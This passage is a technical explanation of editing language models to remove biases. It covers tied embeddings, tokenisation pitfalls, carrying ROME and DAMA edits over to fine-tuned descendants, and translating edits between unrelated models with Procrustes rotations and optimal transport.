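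**Tied embeddings.** GPT-2 uses the same table for input embeddings and unembedding vectors, so changing the entry for "A" would also change how the model represents an "A" in the question. Llama-3.1-8B has separate tables. Code that takes the vector for "A" from the input table works in GPT-2, but in Llama it would add a vector that may have little to do with the letter's logit.

**Tokenisers and prompt formats.** After "Answer:", GPT-2 predicts "A" with a space in front. A chat model often starts its answer on a new line and predicts "A" without the space. With options labelled "(A)", as in the tests by Li and colleagues, the model may produce the bracket first, so it chooses the letter one token later. A label such as "iii" may take several tokens. A developer should therefore check which tokens the model produces before searching for a bias.

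### Copying an edit to a fine-tuned descendant

A fine-tuned model has the same shapes as its base and usually keeps most of its internal organisation. Suppose that fine-tuning changed an MLP output matrix from W to W + F, and that Δ is an edit made for the base model. With the edit copied across, the layer's output for a pattern of neuron activations k is

(W + F + Δ)k = (W + F)k + Δk

If a prompt still produces the same k as in the base model, the edit contributes the same Δk. If fine-tuning has changed k, part of the effect may be lost. In a rank-one edit like ROME's, the contribution is proportional to k\*ᵀC⁻¹k, so if that product falls to 80% of its original value, 80% of the intended change remains.

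When a fix uses a projection, it is better to reapply the projection to the new model than to copy the change it made to the original. In the earlier two-dimensional example, DAMA removes the direction b = (2, 1) and turns the value vector (3, 4) into (−1, 2), a change of (−4, −2). Suppose fine-tuning then moves the original vector to (5, 5). Adding the same change gives (1, 3), whose dot product with b is 5, so some of the bias remains. Projecting (5, 5) instead gives (−1, 2), whose dot product with b is zero.

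Some evidence suggests that copying works. The work on contrastive weight steering reports that a weight vector built from one model can also steer later fine-tuned versions of that model. In the informal medical study, the original and fine-tuned models agreed on the most likely next token 83% of the time outside medicine, which suggests that fine-tuning had left much of the model unchanged. Its author doubts that the method would work after full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

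Further training may also have changed the bias. If it has already halved a stereotypical bias, an edit strong enough for the base model could produce the opposite bias in the descendant. The descendant's bias therefore needs to be measured before and after the edit is copied over.

### Mapping an edit between unrelated models

Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B have MLP matrices of the same size, so a program could add one model's edit to the other without an error. But the models were trained separately, so the copied edit would probably act like random noise.

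A learned mapping tries to find which directions in one model correspond to which in the other. Both models process the same texts, and the program stores their activations as the rows of two tables, X and Y. A method called orthogonal Procrustes then finds the rotation R that makes XR as close as possible to Y. With one such mapping for a layer's inputs and another for its outputs, an edit can be translated as

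Δ′ = R_outᵀ Δ R_in

R_in maps the second model's inputs into the first model's space, Δ computes the change there, and R_outᵀ maps the result back into the second model's space. If the models differ in width, R is rectangular, and the narrower model can't represent every direction in the wider one.

*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) describes THESEUS, a method that uses Procrustes rotations to move the effects of fine-tuning between models of different widths. It reports better results than existing methods on vision and language models. *Transport and Merge* (2026) instead uses optimal transport, which can match one feature in the first model to a weighted mixture of features in the second. It then combines the models' weights according to these matches. It reports consistent gains for low-resource languages and specialist subjects, using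 only a small set of texts to find the matches.

Those results concern adding skills, and removing a bias may be harder. Procrustes minimises the total error over all directions, so a direction with little variance has almost no influence on the fit. If a gender direction accounts for 0.1% of the variance, a mapping that reversed it would add only 0.4% of the total variance to the error. The fit would still look very good, but the translated edit could strengthen the stereotype. *Transport and Merge* also warns that its method may carry over biases and unsafe behaviour from the source model.

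A developer can test for a reversed direction before applying the edit. The texts used for the mapping should include many pairs of sentences that differ only in the relevant word, such as "he" and "she", with some pairs held back for the test. If the mapping is sound, it should convert the difference between the representations of two held-back sentences in the first model into something close to the corresponding difference in the second. The developer should then compare the mapped edit with one computed directly in the second model. Xu and colleagues needed only about five hours on one GPU to train a gender editor for Mistral-7B, so a mapping is only worth using if it takes very little compute or is very accurate.
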